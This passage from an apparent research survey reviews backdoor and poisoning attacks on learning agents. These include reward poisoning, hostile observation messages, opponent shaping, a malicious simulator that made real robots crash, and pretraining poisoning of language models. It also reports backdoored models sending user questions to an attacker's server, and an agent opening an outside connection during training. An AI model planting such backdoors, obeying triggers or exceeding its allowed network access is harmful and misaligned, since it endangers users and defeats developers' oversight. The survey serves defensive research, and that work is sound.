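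With rewards limited to their natural range, Q-Incept had a success rate of 100% in five of seven tasks and 93% in a simulation of computer network defence. The limit doesn't always stop SleeperNets, which still reached 100% in Breakout, where a single action rarely matters much. On Highway Merge, however, SleeperNets reached only 1.5%, even with up to 10% of steps altered, while Q-Incept reached 62%. Q-Incept's rate rose to 93% when the researchers gave it a value network already trained on the clean task, which suggests that having a copy of the victim's task can help an attacker considerably.

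| Attack | Fields the attacker edits | Reward on altered steps | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observation and reward, plus the action in the strong version, during the episode | +1 for the target action, −1 for others | The learner's current action |
| BadRL | Observation and reward, plus the action in the strong version, during the episode | Plus or minus the task's smallest positive reward | The values of actions in the clean task, and the policy's gradients for tuning the trigger |
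| SleeperNets | Observation and reward, after the episode | A bonus for the target action, minus the discounted future value, with a correction to the previous step | The finished episode and the discount factor |
| Q-Incept | Observation, action and reward, after the episode | The highest reward seen for the target action, the lowest for others | The learner's experience throughout training, and the discount factor |

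### Whether such access makes the attack pointless

An intruder who can rewrite training records could probably also steal, ruin or replace the policy without using any of these formulas. Researchers in the field have questioned whether attackers would have this much access. *BAFFLE* (2022) notes that work on live learners often assumes attackers can hack into the environment or manipulate training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* calls the necessary access "unrealistic". In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues describe earlier attacks as assuming almost full control of the training pipeline.

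The usual reply is that a backdoor can outlast the break-in. A company may train a policy on one machine and install it in thousands of vehicles that the intruder could never reach. Further training may not remove the backdoor. *BACKDOORL* (2021) planted backdoors in policies for competitive games and found that fine-tuning did not completely remove them. The intruder could instead overwrite the finished policy file, but editing the records leaves less evidence because the company's own code then produces the policy.

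This reply is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In the four attacks above, the attacker can alter records for most or all of the training run, so the results don't show what a brief break-in could do. Cui and colleagues designed their tuned trigger partly because a network that keeps training on clean data may lose a backdoor. This can't happen to a frozen policy. It might happen to a system that keeps learning after the intruder leaves, although the *BACKDOORL* result is a reason not to count on it.

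The objection is weakest when the attacker has legitimate access. A firm hired to train a policy doesn't need to break in, and a backdoor lets it keep influence over the policy that it would otherwise lose at delivery. Kiourti and colleagues had this case in mind for their strong attacker, and they present their results as an argument against outsourcing training.

Researchers also defend these studies as worst cases that help people plan. The results show that a learner can acquire a backdoor from very few altered records, which justifies Rathbun and colleagues' advice to isolate training machines. A learner that withstands an attacker who can make any change to its records should also withstand one who can make only some of those changes. But a learner that fails against the first attacker may still withstand the second, so we can infer little from an intruder's success about whether a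 trader or a pedestrian would succeed.

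## Influence through observations and ordinary actions alone

Some researchers have studied attackers who never alter training records. The most restricted of these can only add irrelevant information to the learner's observations. Others share a game or task with the learner and make only moves that the rules allow. Both kinds have succeeded in simulation. They needed little access but usually a lot of preparation, which may be harder for an outsider to manage.

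### A message that changes nothing else

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Lu and colleagues start with an ordinary Markov decision process and add a set of possible messages and a function f, which assigns one message to each state. In state s, the learner sees both s and f(s). The message affects neither what happens next nor the reward:

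P(s′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, m′, a) and R(s, m, a) = R(s, m′, a), for any messages m and m′

The function stays the same for a whole training run, so a given state always comes with the same message. The attacker therefore can't add randomness or adjust to the learner's progress. Lu and colleagues suggest that billboards in view of a self-driving car, tags on recommended content and orders placed far from the market price could serve as these messages.

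In one respect, this attacker has more access than it first seems, because the function f takes the state as its input. The attacker has to read the learner's complete state at every step and produce a message before the learner acts. Without that read access, f could only return the same message in every state, which would give the learner no information about its current state. A billboard's message depends partly on the state, because a car sees it in only one place, but it can't respond to the car's speed.

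### Why tables are immune and neural networks are not

A *table-based* learner stores a separate entry for every situation it can tell apart. The paper's first proposition is that messages have no effect on such a learner's policy, whatever its learning rule. The only condition is that, for each state, the learner starts with the same entry for every possible message.

Suppose a task has three states, A, B and C, and two possible messages, so the table has six rows. If the attacker pairs A and B with message 1 and C with message 2, the learner uses only the rows (A, 1), (B, 1) and (C, 2). An attacker who paired them differently would lead it to use a different set of three rows. The rows for each state start out equal, and updating one row doesn't change the others. The learners facing these two attackers therefore begin with the same behaviour, face the same chances of every event, and make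 the same updates, with the message determining only which row stores each update.

The second proposition covers any learner guaranteed to find the best policy in every Markov decision process. Such a learner still finds a best policy when an attacker adds messages, and its expected return is the same as without them. This is because a task with messages is also a Markov decision process, and the messages don't change the best achievable value of each action. The proposition doesn't limit how long learning takes, and Lu and colleagues note that an attacker may slow the learner down considerably. A firm that stops training on a fixed date would deploy whatever policy it had by then.

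Neural networks have neither protection. A network uses the same weights to compute its output in every state, so an update in one state also changes its behaviour in others. An attacker can influence how updates spread by choosing which states have similar messages.

Lu and colleagues looked for this effect in Cartpole, a task in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the learner's experience into ten groups by how far into an episode each step came, then calculated how each group alone would change the weights. With hostile messages, the changes from early steps conflicted with those from late steps, so learning one part of the task interfered with learning the other, while with messages designed to help, the changes pointed in similar directions. This evidence comes from one simple task, but the first proposition also supports the explanation, because if messages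 can't affect a table, any harm they do must come through how the network generalises from one state to another.

### What the messages achieved

To find a harmful function, Lu and colleagues used *evolution strategies*, a method that improves a design by trying many slightly altered copies. They trained a new victim from scratch alongside each copy and scored the copy by the victim's average reward over the whole training run. They then shifted the design towards the copies whose victims had done worst, and repeated this. All the victims learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method.

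They tested the attack in Cartpole and three other tasks: Pendulum, where the learner swings a pendulum upright; Reacher, where it moves a robot arm to a target; and a simplified version of the game Breakout. For comparison, other victims received messages of all zeros or messages from a fixed random function. In all four tasks, victims that received hostile messages learned much less well than either comparison group. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so the damage is hard to express as a single number.

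The messages made up a large part of the input in the three control tasks:

| Task | Numbers describing the state | Numbers the attacker added | Attacker's share of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Reacher | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| Breakout | 400 | 32 | 7% |

An outsider would rarely supply a third of what a commercial system observes. The Breakout result is therefore the most informative of the four about larger systems, although 7% is still a large share. In Cartpole, letting the attacker add more numbers did little further harm.

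Victims learned faster when they received messages designed to help them. In Pendulum, even random messages improved learning compared with messages of all zeros. Irrelevant inputs can evidently change how well a network learns even when nobody intends it, so such a change isn't proof of an attack.

Lu and colleagues also tested an attacker with more freedom, which did worse. It kept learning while the victim trained, could send random messages and could practise against the current victim, but the victim eventually learned to ignore it. The researchers attribute this to the attacker optimising against the victim as it was at the time, without accounting for how the victim would develop later.

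In a separate experiment, the attacker used one function during training and a second one afterwards to control the finished policy. In Reacher, for example, the victim learned to reach for a blue circle, but after training the attacker's messages directed the arm to a point the attacker chose instead. In Cartpole, Pendulum and Reacher, this control worked almost as well as training a policy directly for the attacker's goal, even though the attacker had never practised on that victim. The messages sent during training helped make victims respond strongly and predictably to later messages. Ten Pendulum victims trained this way reacted almost identically to a given message. This kind of control requires the attacker to send messages after deployment, and Lu and colleagues didn't demonstrate it in Breakout.

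### Practising on copies of the victim

The attacker needs to know a lot about the victim, though not its weights. Each of the roughly 8.4 million practice victims in the Cartpole attack completed a full training run on the real task, with the real reward formula and the eventual target's learning method. The ten victims used for testing differed from the practice victims only in their random starting points. The main experiments therefore don't show what happens when the attacker guesses the learning method wrong or has an inaccurate copy of the task.

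Such practice was feasible because the tasks were small. A Cartpole victim finished training after 32 updates. The attacker needed 20 hours on four graphics processors to learn how to control Reacher victims after their training. An attacker could not repeat months of live training on customers or traffic thousands of times, so they would need a fast simulator that closely matched the real system. A former employee or supplier might have one, and anyone might if the operator trains on a public simulator with published settings.

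Lu and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need a specially added message channel, because real observations already contain parts that the task doesn't need. They say this in reply to the common objection that no engineer would give an outsider such a channel. Earlier research had found that a Cartpole policy needs only two of the four standard inputs. When the researchers let the attacker disturb the two unneeded inputs, it did about as much damage as it had with added inputs. It did far more when it could disturb all four, because it could then make different states look alike.

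This reply is convincing about the channel, but the attacker still needs a copy of the task. A reviewer should take the attack seriously if an outsider can both write to a sizeable part of the observation and reproduce the training. The evidence is much weaker if the outsider can't reproduce the training.

Other attacks that seem to use only observations may require more access than their descriptions suggest. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes an attacker who controls only a robot's camera images. However, its method continues training a policy that has already learned to navigate, adding an objective that pushes the robot directly towards the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is in view. An attacker who could only change the camera images, for example by leaving a printed pattern on the floor, could not add that objective to someone else's training code.

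### Moves can change the reward

Another participant's moves can affect even a table-based learner, because they change the rewards it receives. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) measured how much a well-informed player could gain this way. One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

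The victim keeps one estimate for each of its actions. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took 5% of the way towards the payoff it received. The strategic player knows the payoffs and this rule, and sees every move, so it can calculate the victim's current estimates exactly without access to the machine that stores them. It treats those estimates as the state of a Markov decision process and works out which moves will bring it the most reward as the estimates change.

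When two ordinary Q-learners played each other, they cooperated 95% of the time. When the strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the strategic player often defected while getting the learner to cooperate. Its utility, a discounted average of its payoffs, rose from 0.1041 to 0.2051. Such influence can also help the other players. In a three-player game where everyone had the same goal, strategic play raised every player's average payoff from 0.1593 to 0.2396.

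Arslantas and colleagues gave their player complete knowledge to set a benchmark for less capable ones. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested a player, which they call a *shaper*, that had to discover from experience how its victim learned. The shaper and victim were copies of a small language model with about two billion parameters. The victim updated itself after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated itself only after a series of five games, so its training took into account how the victim had changed between games.

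In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, and each earned 1 point per round. An ordinary learner playing against a shaper earned only 0.10, while the shaper earned 3.96. The shaper began training with a high rate of cooperation, cut it sharply, held it steady for a while so that its victim would keep cooperating, and then reduced it slowly. Simply giving one player a summary of past moves didn't produce this effect.

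These results show that a participant can steer a learner without knowing its update rule in advance. But the shaper had hundreds of rounds of training to learn how this opponent responded, and a passer-by who meets a robot once has no comparable opportunity. Each player also had only two actions, and Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test larger models or games with more choices.

### How hard it is to find good moves

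Theory suggests a participant can often do fairly well against a learner but may struggle to find the best plan. Much of it concerns *no-regret* learners, which over time do almost as well as if they had chosen the single best action throughout. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, a player facing any such learner can earn on average almost as much as its Stackelberg value, the amount it would earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other side choose the best response.

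A player can earn more than this against some learners, but planning how to do so can be difficult. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show this in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* for a player that knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan whose reward is within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's, even if the player can randomise. The result covers many learners that rarely choose an action once its past results have fallen well behind another's.

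In *zero-sum* games, by contrast, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the player can choose the best response to the learner's current behaviour in each round. Against a no-regret learner, the player's average reward approaches that of the best plan as the game continues, and the calculation is efficient if the learner's responses are easy to compute.

Defenders shouldn't rely on the hardness result for protection. It concerns the most difficult games, which the researchers constructed for the proof, and rules out only a guarantee of near-best results for the attacker. They may settle for much less, and may face a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma.

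### Forcing a particular policy

Making a learner adopt one chosen policy is harder than profiting from its mistakes. In the two-agent attack of Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker controls the learner's peer, and the attack is measured by how much it changes the peer's normal behavior. The learner finds a near-optimal response to the peer's changed behavior. The attacker wants the chosen policy to beat every alternative by a margin, ε, so that even an imperfect learner will adopt it.

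A one-round example shows why this can be impossible. The peer can play *a* or *b*, and the learner can play *a*, play *b* or do nothing. The learner earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for playing the other action, and r, a number between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing.

If the peer plays *a* with probability p, the learner expects to earn p from playing *a* and 1 − p from playing *b*. One of these is always at least 0.5. The attacker's best option is to set p to 0.5, and the attack then works only if

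r ≥ 0.5 + ε

When the reward for doing nothing is r = 0.6, an unpredictable peer makes doing nothing the best choice by a margin of 0.1. When r = 0.4, nothing the peer does can make it the best choice. An attacker who could edit rewards would raise r above 1.

In larger tasks, the peer's behaviour affects both the learner's rewards and the states it goes on to visit. Because these effects interact, deciding whether the attack can succeed is NP-hard. Mohammadi and colleagues show that a fast method for deciding this could also solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. An efficient calculation gives the answer in some special cases, such as when the peer affects only rewards and the learner keeps visiting every state while following the chosen policy.

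The researchers also prove a minimum cost for any successful attack:

cost ≥ ((1 − γ) / 2) × D / (R + γV)

Here R is the size of the largest reward, and V is the largest value of any state under the chosen policy and the peer's normal behaviour. D is the most the learner could gain by departing from the chosen policy in a single state, adjusted for how often it would visit that state. It measures how unattractive the policy is before the attack, so a policy that the learner already nearly prefers may take little effort to induce.

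The true cost can be well above this minimum. Suppose the peer in the one-round example always plays *a* by default, and r is 0.6. Then D is 0.4, R is 1 and γ is 0, which gives a minimum cost of 0.2. Doing nothing becomes the best choice only when the peer plays *a* less than 60% of the time. That requires moving just over 0.4 of probability from *a* to *b*, at a cost of about 0.8.

In one experiment, the learner runs a warehouse with room for nine items and decides how many to buy. The attacker controls customer demand, which is normally random, and wants the learner to restock to exactly seven items whenever it has fewer. Mohammadi and colleagues weakened the attacker by making demand follow its plan only some of the time and behave normally otherwise. The less influence the attacker had, the harder it was to force the restocking policy, and below a certain level the search found no attack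 that worked. One might still have existed, since the search doesn't check every possibility.

Few attackers fully control demand. A single customer among hundreds corresponds to an attacker who controls a very small share of the peer's behaviour, and this method is least likely to succeed in that case. Poor learners were also harder to steer than good ones, because the attacker's chosen policy had to beat the alternatives by a wider margin.

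How much the attacker needs to know depends on the method. The warehouse attack used a complete model of the environment, including the learner's rewards. Another method replaced this model with repeated practice against a simulated learner. In a test where the attacker could physically block the learner's path along a line, this method worked better when the simulated learner was trained alongside the attacker than when it behaved at random.

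### An opponent that rewards the learner by losing

In SCAB, the supply-chain attack by Liu and colleagues, a developer downloads a practice opponent that sees only what any opponent would see and never edits an observation or reward. Rathbun and colleagues show that someone who supplies the simulator instead can affect much more.

Before releasing the opponent, the attacker prepares three components:

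- **A normal policy**, which tries to win. The researchers trained ten policies against each other and kept the best.
- **A losing policy**, which gives points away as fast as possible. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround it drives into the nearest wall.
- **A detector**, which works out the learner's last move from changes on the screen. It was over 99.5% accurate in all three games.

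During the victim's training, the opponent repeats the following steps:

1. It plays normally. At each step, there is a small chance that it will start a trigger.
2. To give the trigger, it makes a fixed series of moves. In the main experiments, it does nothing for four steps.
3. It resumes normal play and uses the detector to check whether the learner responds with the moves that the attacker wants, which are also to do nothing for four steps.
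4. If the learner responds correctly, the opponent switches to its losing policy until it has given away a set amount of reward. Otherwise, it goes back to step 1.

The learner scores more points after it stands still in response to the trigger, so it learns to value standing still at that moment. Every record is accurate, because the learner did stand still and did score the points that followed. After training, any opponent that knows the trigger can use it to make the learner freeze and then take advantage.

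Liu and colleagues describe the main experiments as corrupting 3% of the training data, but this understates how much the opponent does. The 3% is the chance that the opponent starts a trigger at each step of normal play. On average, it plays about 33 normal steps before starting a trigger that lasts four steps, so roughly a tenth of its moves are trigger moves even if the learner never responds. If the learner does respond, the opponent deliberately loses, which affects further steps.

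The headline success rate of over 90% comes from the best of 12 combinations of game, learning method and network. The table shows all 12, using a 3% chance of starting a trigger. DQN stands for deep Q-network. The convolutional networks received only the ten most recent frames, while the recurrent networks could also retain information from earlier ones. Each pair of scores gives the learner's average result without triggers, then its result when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on trigger moves.

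| Game | Network | Success rate, PPO | Success rate, DQN | Scores, PPO | Scores, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Convolutional | 34.4% | 31.4% | 15.3 → 9.4 | 13.0 → 8.6 |
| Pong | Recurrent | 48.0% | 39.0% | 14.1 → 3.7 | 14.0 → 5.5 |
| Boxing | Convolutional | 35.0% | 33.8% | 87.6 → 57.1 | 78.3 → 56.2 |
| Boxing | Recurrent | 91.3% | 86.5% | 82.6 → 13.1 | 80.5 → 27.4 |
| Surround | Convolutional | 67.3% | 53.4% | 8.9 → 5.0 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
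| Surround | Recurrent | 83.2% | 84.4% | 9.0 → 0.7 | 9.3 → 1.3 |

In half of the combinations, the trigger worked less than half the time. Recurrent networks were more vulnerable in every comparison, probably because they are better at connecting a response with a reward that arrives later. The attack also did well in Boxing and Surround, where players have to pay close attention to each other, whereas a learner can play Pong well while mostly ignoring its opponent.

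Even a 31% success rate reflects a real backdoor, because standing still for four steps otherwise made up only 0.7% of behaviour in one Surround test. But a defender who considers only the 90% figure would overestimate what the attack can do to an arbitrary learner.

### Whether the victim would notice

The attack sometimes harmed the learner's ordinary play. With PPO and a convolutional network, a learner trained on Pong without an attack scored 18.9. With a 3% chance of a trigger at each step, it scored 15.3, and with 5% it scored 12.2. At 1%, its normal score was 18.8 and the trigger still worked 33.4% of the time, so a patient attacker could have accepted that success rate and left ordinary scores almost unchanged.

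Liu and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to tell attacked training from clean training. They support this with averages from the 1% setting, but one of those averages does show a difference. Surround episodes lasted 1,837 steps under attack and 1,241 in clean training. A developer with no clean run for comparison might not notice this, though someone who watched individual games might wonder why a competent opponent sometimes drove straight into a wall.

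In Pong, triggers and responses worked much better when they repeated one move three times than when they mixed moves. With one target response, for instance, a trigger of three upward moves succeeded 65.1% of the time, while two upward moves and one downward succeeded only 14.5% of the time. The researchers also tried teaching the opponent when to give triggers. Its success rates were generally above 80% during training but only 12% to 26% in later tests, because it had learned to pick moments when the learner could stand still without much harm to its own play.

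The attack also worked in other tasks. In a four-player version of Pong, the trigger succeeded 42.1% of the time against a single victim. When the attacker was the learner's teammate, it punished the learner for not responding, and the trigger succeeded 41.7% of the time. In a task with continuous movements, the trigger succeeded 78.0% of the time, but the learner's normal score fell from −24.4 to −42.7, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

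Further training against normal opponents only partly removed the backdoor when Liu and colleagues tested this with PPO and a recurrent network in Surround. The backdoor's success rate fell from 83.2% to 78.5% after 64,000 extra steps and to 69.5% after 128,000. By then the learner scored 9.4 without triggers and 3.1 when triggers took up 30% of the opponent's steps. Most of the fall in the success rate came within the first 102,400 steps, and it changed little after that. Longer training might do more, but a developer can't assume that brief clean training will be enough.

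The attacker is better placed than most outsiders. The opponent is present throughout training, meets the learner repeatedly, and can give it reward at any time. The opponent can also lose without any harm that matters to the attacker. A pedestrian, by contrast, has no obvious way to give reward to a delivery robot, and a trader who loses on purpose loses real money.

The supplied opponent also needs program code beyond an ordinary neural network, because it must track its own rewards and switch between winning, giving the trigger, watching and losing. A developer who accepts only network weights and runs them in their own code would block the attack in its present form. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide these functions inside the network.

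## Influence through simulators, models and data supplied by others

Most developers train with something that others supplied, such as a downloaded simulator, a model that another organisation trained, or text from the public web. The suppliers never access the training machine, but some can influence the result far more than the practice opponent in SCAB, which could only make legal moves.

### How a simulator can plant a backdoor without touching the reward

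Rathbun and colleagues call their simulator attack Daze. The attacker can't see or edit the reward but controls what each action does, which turns out to be enough:

1. The simulator works normally most of the time. At each step, there is a small chance that it adds the trigger to the observation it returns.
2. If the learner responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry the action out. It returns the same observation without the trigger, and the learner chooses again.
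3. If the learner responds with anything else, it loses control for several steps while the simulator carries out random actions instead. The observations carry a distinctive mark during this time.

Suppose a robot's expected return from its current position is 10, and a few random movements would cut this to 6. When the trigger appears, the target action is worth about 10 and any other action about 6. The attacker doesn't need to know either number, because the developer's own formula gives random movement a low score. In SleeperNets, the attacker has to calculate a false reward for every altered step.

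The learner also never observes what the target action would have done. If that action is to accelerate, a simulated robot that issues the command when the trigger appears stays where it is and loses almost no reward, but a real robot's motors would carry it out.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy optimal in the altered simulator is also optimal for the original task and always takes the target action when the trigger is present. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. If the random movements in the example had left the return at 10, the target action would have had no advantage. Random actions can leave the return unchanged at some points in a task, such as where two routes to a destination are equally long. The researchers still expect the attack to work if random actions are likely to do harm a little later.

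The proof covers a version in which the simulator responds to the target action by moving the robot as the learner's own policy would have moved it. A simulator's developer can't consult that policy, so the practical version uses a *null transition* (step 2 above), which returns the clean observation and lets the learner supply the action itself. This adds one step in which nothing moves. The developer's code still scores that step, so the target action slightly lowers the score in a task that penalizes delay.

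The practical version also makes the punishment longer when a command misses the target by more, so the learner can approach the target gradually. Motor commands in the test tasks ran from −1 to 1. With the usual setting, a miss of 0.5 was followed by four random steps, and a miss of 2 by sixteen. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the setting for punishment length mattered more than how often the trigger appeared. The shortest punishments gave success rates of 25% to 40%, and the longest gave 86% to 98%.

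### Success rates in simulation

The table shows results for five robot tasks in simulation, with the trigger appearing on 1% of steps. An attempt counted as a success if every motor command came within 0.2 of the target.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Return without trigger, Daze | Return, clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
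| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

In the first three tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag, added as an extra number at the end of the learner's input. A developer might notice the extra input, and a physical robot would have no sensor that could switch it on. These results are good evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor without access to rewards, but they don't show that anyone could activate it later.

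The comparison also somewhat favors Daze. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for tasks with a short list of possible actions, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous movement. They suggest that the older attacks' low scores may mean they need a better adaptation. The 1% also counts only the steps with a trigger, and the steps with random actions made up another 0.2% to 2.3% of training.

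Daze did about as well as the older attacks on four Atari games, where those attacks work as intended. The trigger was a small chequered patch in a corner of the screen, shown on 0.3% of steps. Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for SleeperNets, 99.2% to 100% for Q-Incept and 88.2% to 98.6% for TrojDRL. These tests used PPO. Daze was less reliable against deep Q-networks in Breakout, where it succeeded 74.1% of the time, or 90.1% when the trigger appeared on 1% of steps.

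### Two physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues then transferred the Intersection and Waiter policies to real robots, which was the first demonstration of a reinforcement learning backdoor on robotic hardware. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot had to let another robot cross before driving on. In Waiter, a Fetch robot carried a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both robots used depth cameras, and the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling.

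When the foam was in view, the Turtlebot accelerated into the other robot, and the Fetch turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball. The evidence is videos and, for each task, a plot of the robot's movements in one run with the trigger and one without. The researchers give no success rate for the hardware, so the figures of 92.3% and 93.2% apply only to the simulator.

They also knew things an outside supplier would not. They built the simulated rooms to match the real ones, down to the size and the flat walls, and chose target actions that would cause a crash in these tasks. The supplier of a general-purpose simulator doesn't know what its users will train. It could still plant a response to a piece of foam, but the response might be harmless.

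### What a code review of a simulator could find

A popular open-source simulator seems an unlikely place for this attack, because anyone who reads the code could notice a malicious change. It would be easier to hide a change in a little-known add-on, an altered copy of a well-known simulator or a cloud service that keeps its code private. Anyone who controls one of these could have all the access the attack requires, which makes Daze more realistic than attacks that need memory-level access.

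In its simplest form, Daze is a short piece of code wrapped around a legitimate simulator. Robotics developers deliberately vary images and disturb actions in training to prepare a policy for the real world, a practice called *domain randomisation*. This makes Daze easier to hide, because a malicious developer can pass off odd shapes in the image and disturbed actions as randomisation. A reviewer should look for disturbances that depend on which action the learner has just chosen, because ordinary randomisation rarely needs that information.

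Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can read, but admit that reading it may not be enough. Without the code, a developer can log each command and compare it with the movement that followed. Random actions would appear as mismatches, and null transitions would appear as steps where the simulated world did not change. Some existing defences look for a trigger by comparing suspect data with clean data, so a developer whose only data comes from the malicious simulator cannot use them. Running the same policy in a second, independent simulator might help.

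### Planting text on the public web

Developers of language models first *pretrain* them on huge collections of text, mostly from the web, then *fine-tune* them on example answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. Almost anyone can publish text that might end up in the pretraining data.

Some publishers distributed public datasets only as lists of web addresses. A few of the domains had expired, so an attacker could take over part of a dataset by buying them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that $60 of expired domains would have given a buyer control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections. The publishers of six of the ten datasets they examined have since added checks that reveal whether a file has changed. These checks don't help if the material was already malicious when the publisher first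 collected it.

More recent research has tested how much malicious text an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

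A poisoning rate can therefore mislead a reviewer, since the number of poisoned documents mattered here rather than their share of the training data. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the result doesn't show 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

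The attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. They inserted text into stored copies of web pages and ran these through the filters that one open model's developers use:

chance of inclusion = 3.4% (page has comments) × 71.9% (comment survives text extraction) × 5.5% (page passes the filters) ≈ 0.13%

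At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Skipping pages without a comment section would raise the rate to about 4% and cut the number of pages to roughly 6,000. Automated posting could easily cover that many, but the test used stored pages, so moderators and spam filters had no chance to intervene. The comments also averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in Souly's experiments, so 250 of them might not be enough. Adverts failed completely because their text never reached the extracted page.

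Real campaigns have had mixed results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, for the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 pages a year later. But being archived is only the first step toward influencing a model. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B could complete an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

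### What later training does to a backdoor

Whether clean training at the end removes behaviour planted at the start seems to depend on how that behaviour scores in the later training.

A backdoor fades if later training discourages the behaviour it triggers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a phrase that made models comply with harmful requests. It worked over 90% of the time after fine-tuning. Clean training on human preferences, which favours harmless answers, cut this to nearly zero but left the backdoor dormant. In one set-up, poisoning only the preference data also had very little effect, but poisoning both the fine-tuning and preference data brought the backdoor back. A test after each stage, with the other stage clean, would have missed this.

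A backdoor can survive later training that has little to do with the behaviour it triggers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text of models, then used clean data to turn them into command-line assistants. When a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name, the poisoned assistant would download and run the attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. The rate on ordinary requests was zero, and the poisoning didn't reduce the models' general ability.

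That 0.1% amounts to about half a million documents. At a 4% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments to place that many. With 2,500 documents and a different, harder trigger, the rate was only 1.4%, in a single training run. So the experiment shows that a dangerous backdoor can last through all the later stages, but a reliable one may need far more than 250 documents.

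Third, the planted behaviour may earn a higher reward, in which case clean reinforcement learning makes the backdoor stronger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* demonstrates this with poisoned fine-tuning examples that teach the model to send the user's question to the attacker's server, which replies with the correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time.

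During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If it writes four answers and only the one that used the server is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The answer that used the server is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below, so the model becomes more likely to use the server next time.

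The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial one. By the end of training, the models contacted the server on 40% to 98% of training questions and 13% to 30% of questions from other datasets. In one run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the contact rate rose from 2% to 97%. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

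After release, the model can also send users' questions to the server. The server's replies during training have lasting effects too. When the server added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its answers, Qwen's mentions of that brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%. When it added insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to new coding prompts rose from 6% to 72%, even among answers written without the server, so blocking the server after training would not undo the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation but still sent out the questions.

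The attack depends on several conditions:

- **Network access.** The model must be able to reach the server throughout training.
- **Public training questions.** The server answered from a table of public datasets that covered every question in training and testing, which is close to the best case for an attacker.
- **Similar data at both stages.** The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data must partly overlap.
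- **A strong enough start.** Reinforcement learning failed to amplify a backdoor from a more lightly poisoned dataset, even after 600 steps.

The researchers consider it hard in practice for an attacker to both poison an earlier stage and keep a server reachable. This seems fair for a stranger, but less so for someone who publishes a popular base model or fine-tuning dataset, because they can already poison the earlier stage and need only the network connection. Some training environments provide one. The paper cites an agent at Alibaba that opened a connection to an outside machine during reinforcement learning, which the company discovered only through firewall alerts.

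### Checking the origin and contents of supplied models and data

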